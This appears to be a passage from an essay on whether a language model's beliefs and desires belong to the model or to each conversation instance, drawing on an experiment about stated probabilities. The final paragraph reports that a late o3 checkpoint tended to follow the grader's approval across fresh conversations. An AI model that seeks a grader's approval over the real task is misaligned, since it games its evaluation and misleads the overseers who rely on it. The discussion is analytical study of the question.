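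The reasoning that came before the question accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities that a model stated for the same case. If only the weights mattered, the choice of reasoning should have made no difference. For example, if a model states 0.5 and 0.7 after one piece of reasoning, and 0.3 and 0.5 after another, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. The variance between these averages and the variance around each of them are both 0.01, so the choice of reasoning accounts for half of the total.

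Smolin and Wilder could generally predict a model's decisions from its stated probabilities, and the reverse, more accurately when both came from the same piece of reasoning. The improvement was sometimes substantial. Predictions based on a different piece of reasoning about the same case were still better than chance. Instances of a model therefore seem to start with similar beliefs, which can then diverge as each instance reasons.

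This is good evidence for treating an instance's beliefs as partly its own, at least for these models and tasks. It doesn't rule out a single believer whose opinions change, since one person can reach different estimates on different days. But people usually remember what they concluded yesterday, while one conversation with a chatbot may have no access to another. An experimenter could also give one model's reasoning to a different model. If the second model stated similar probabilities, the belief would depend more on the text than on the weights of the model that wrote it.

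The experiment concerned beliefs, and the answer may be different for desires. In the late o3 checkpoint, the tendency to follow the grader appeared in new conversations with no shared text, so it must have come largely from the weights. One could say that a single model wants the grader's approval, or that each instance starts with its own desire for it. The choice would matter if a user persuaded one instance to ignore the grader. If the desire belonged to that instance, it might be gone, but the instance in the next conversation would still start with its own.
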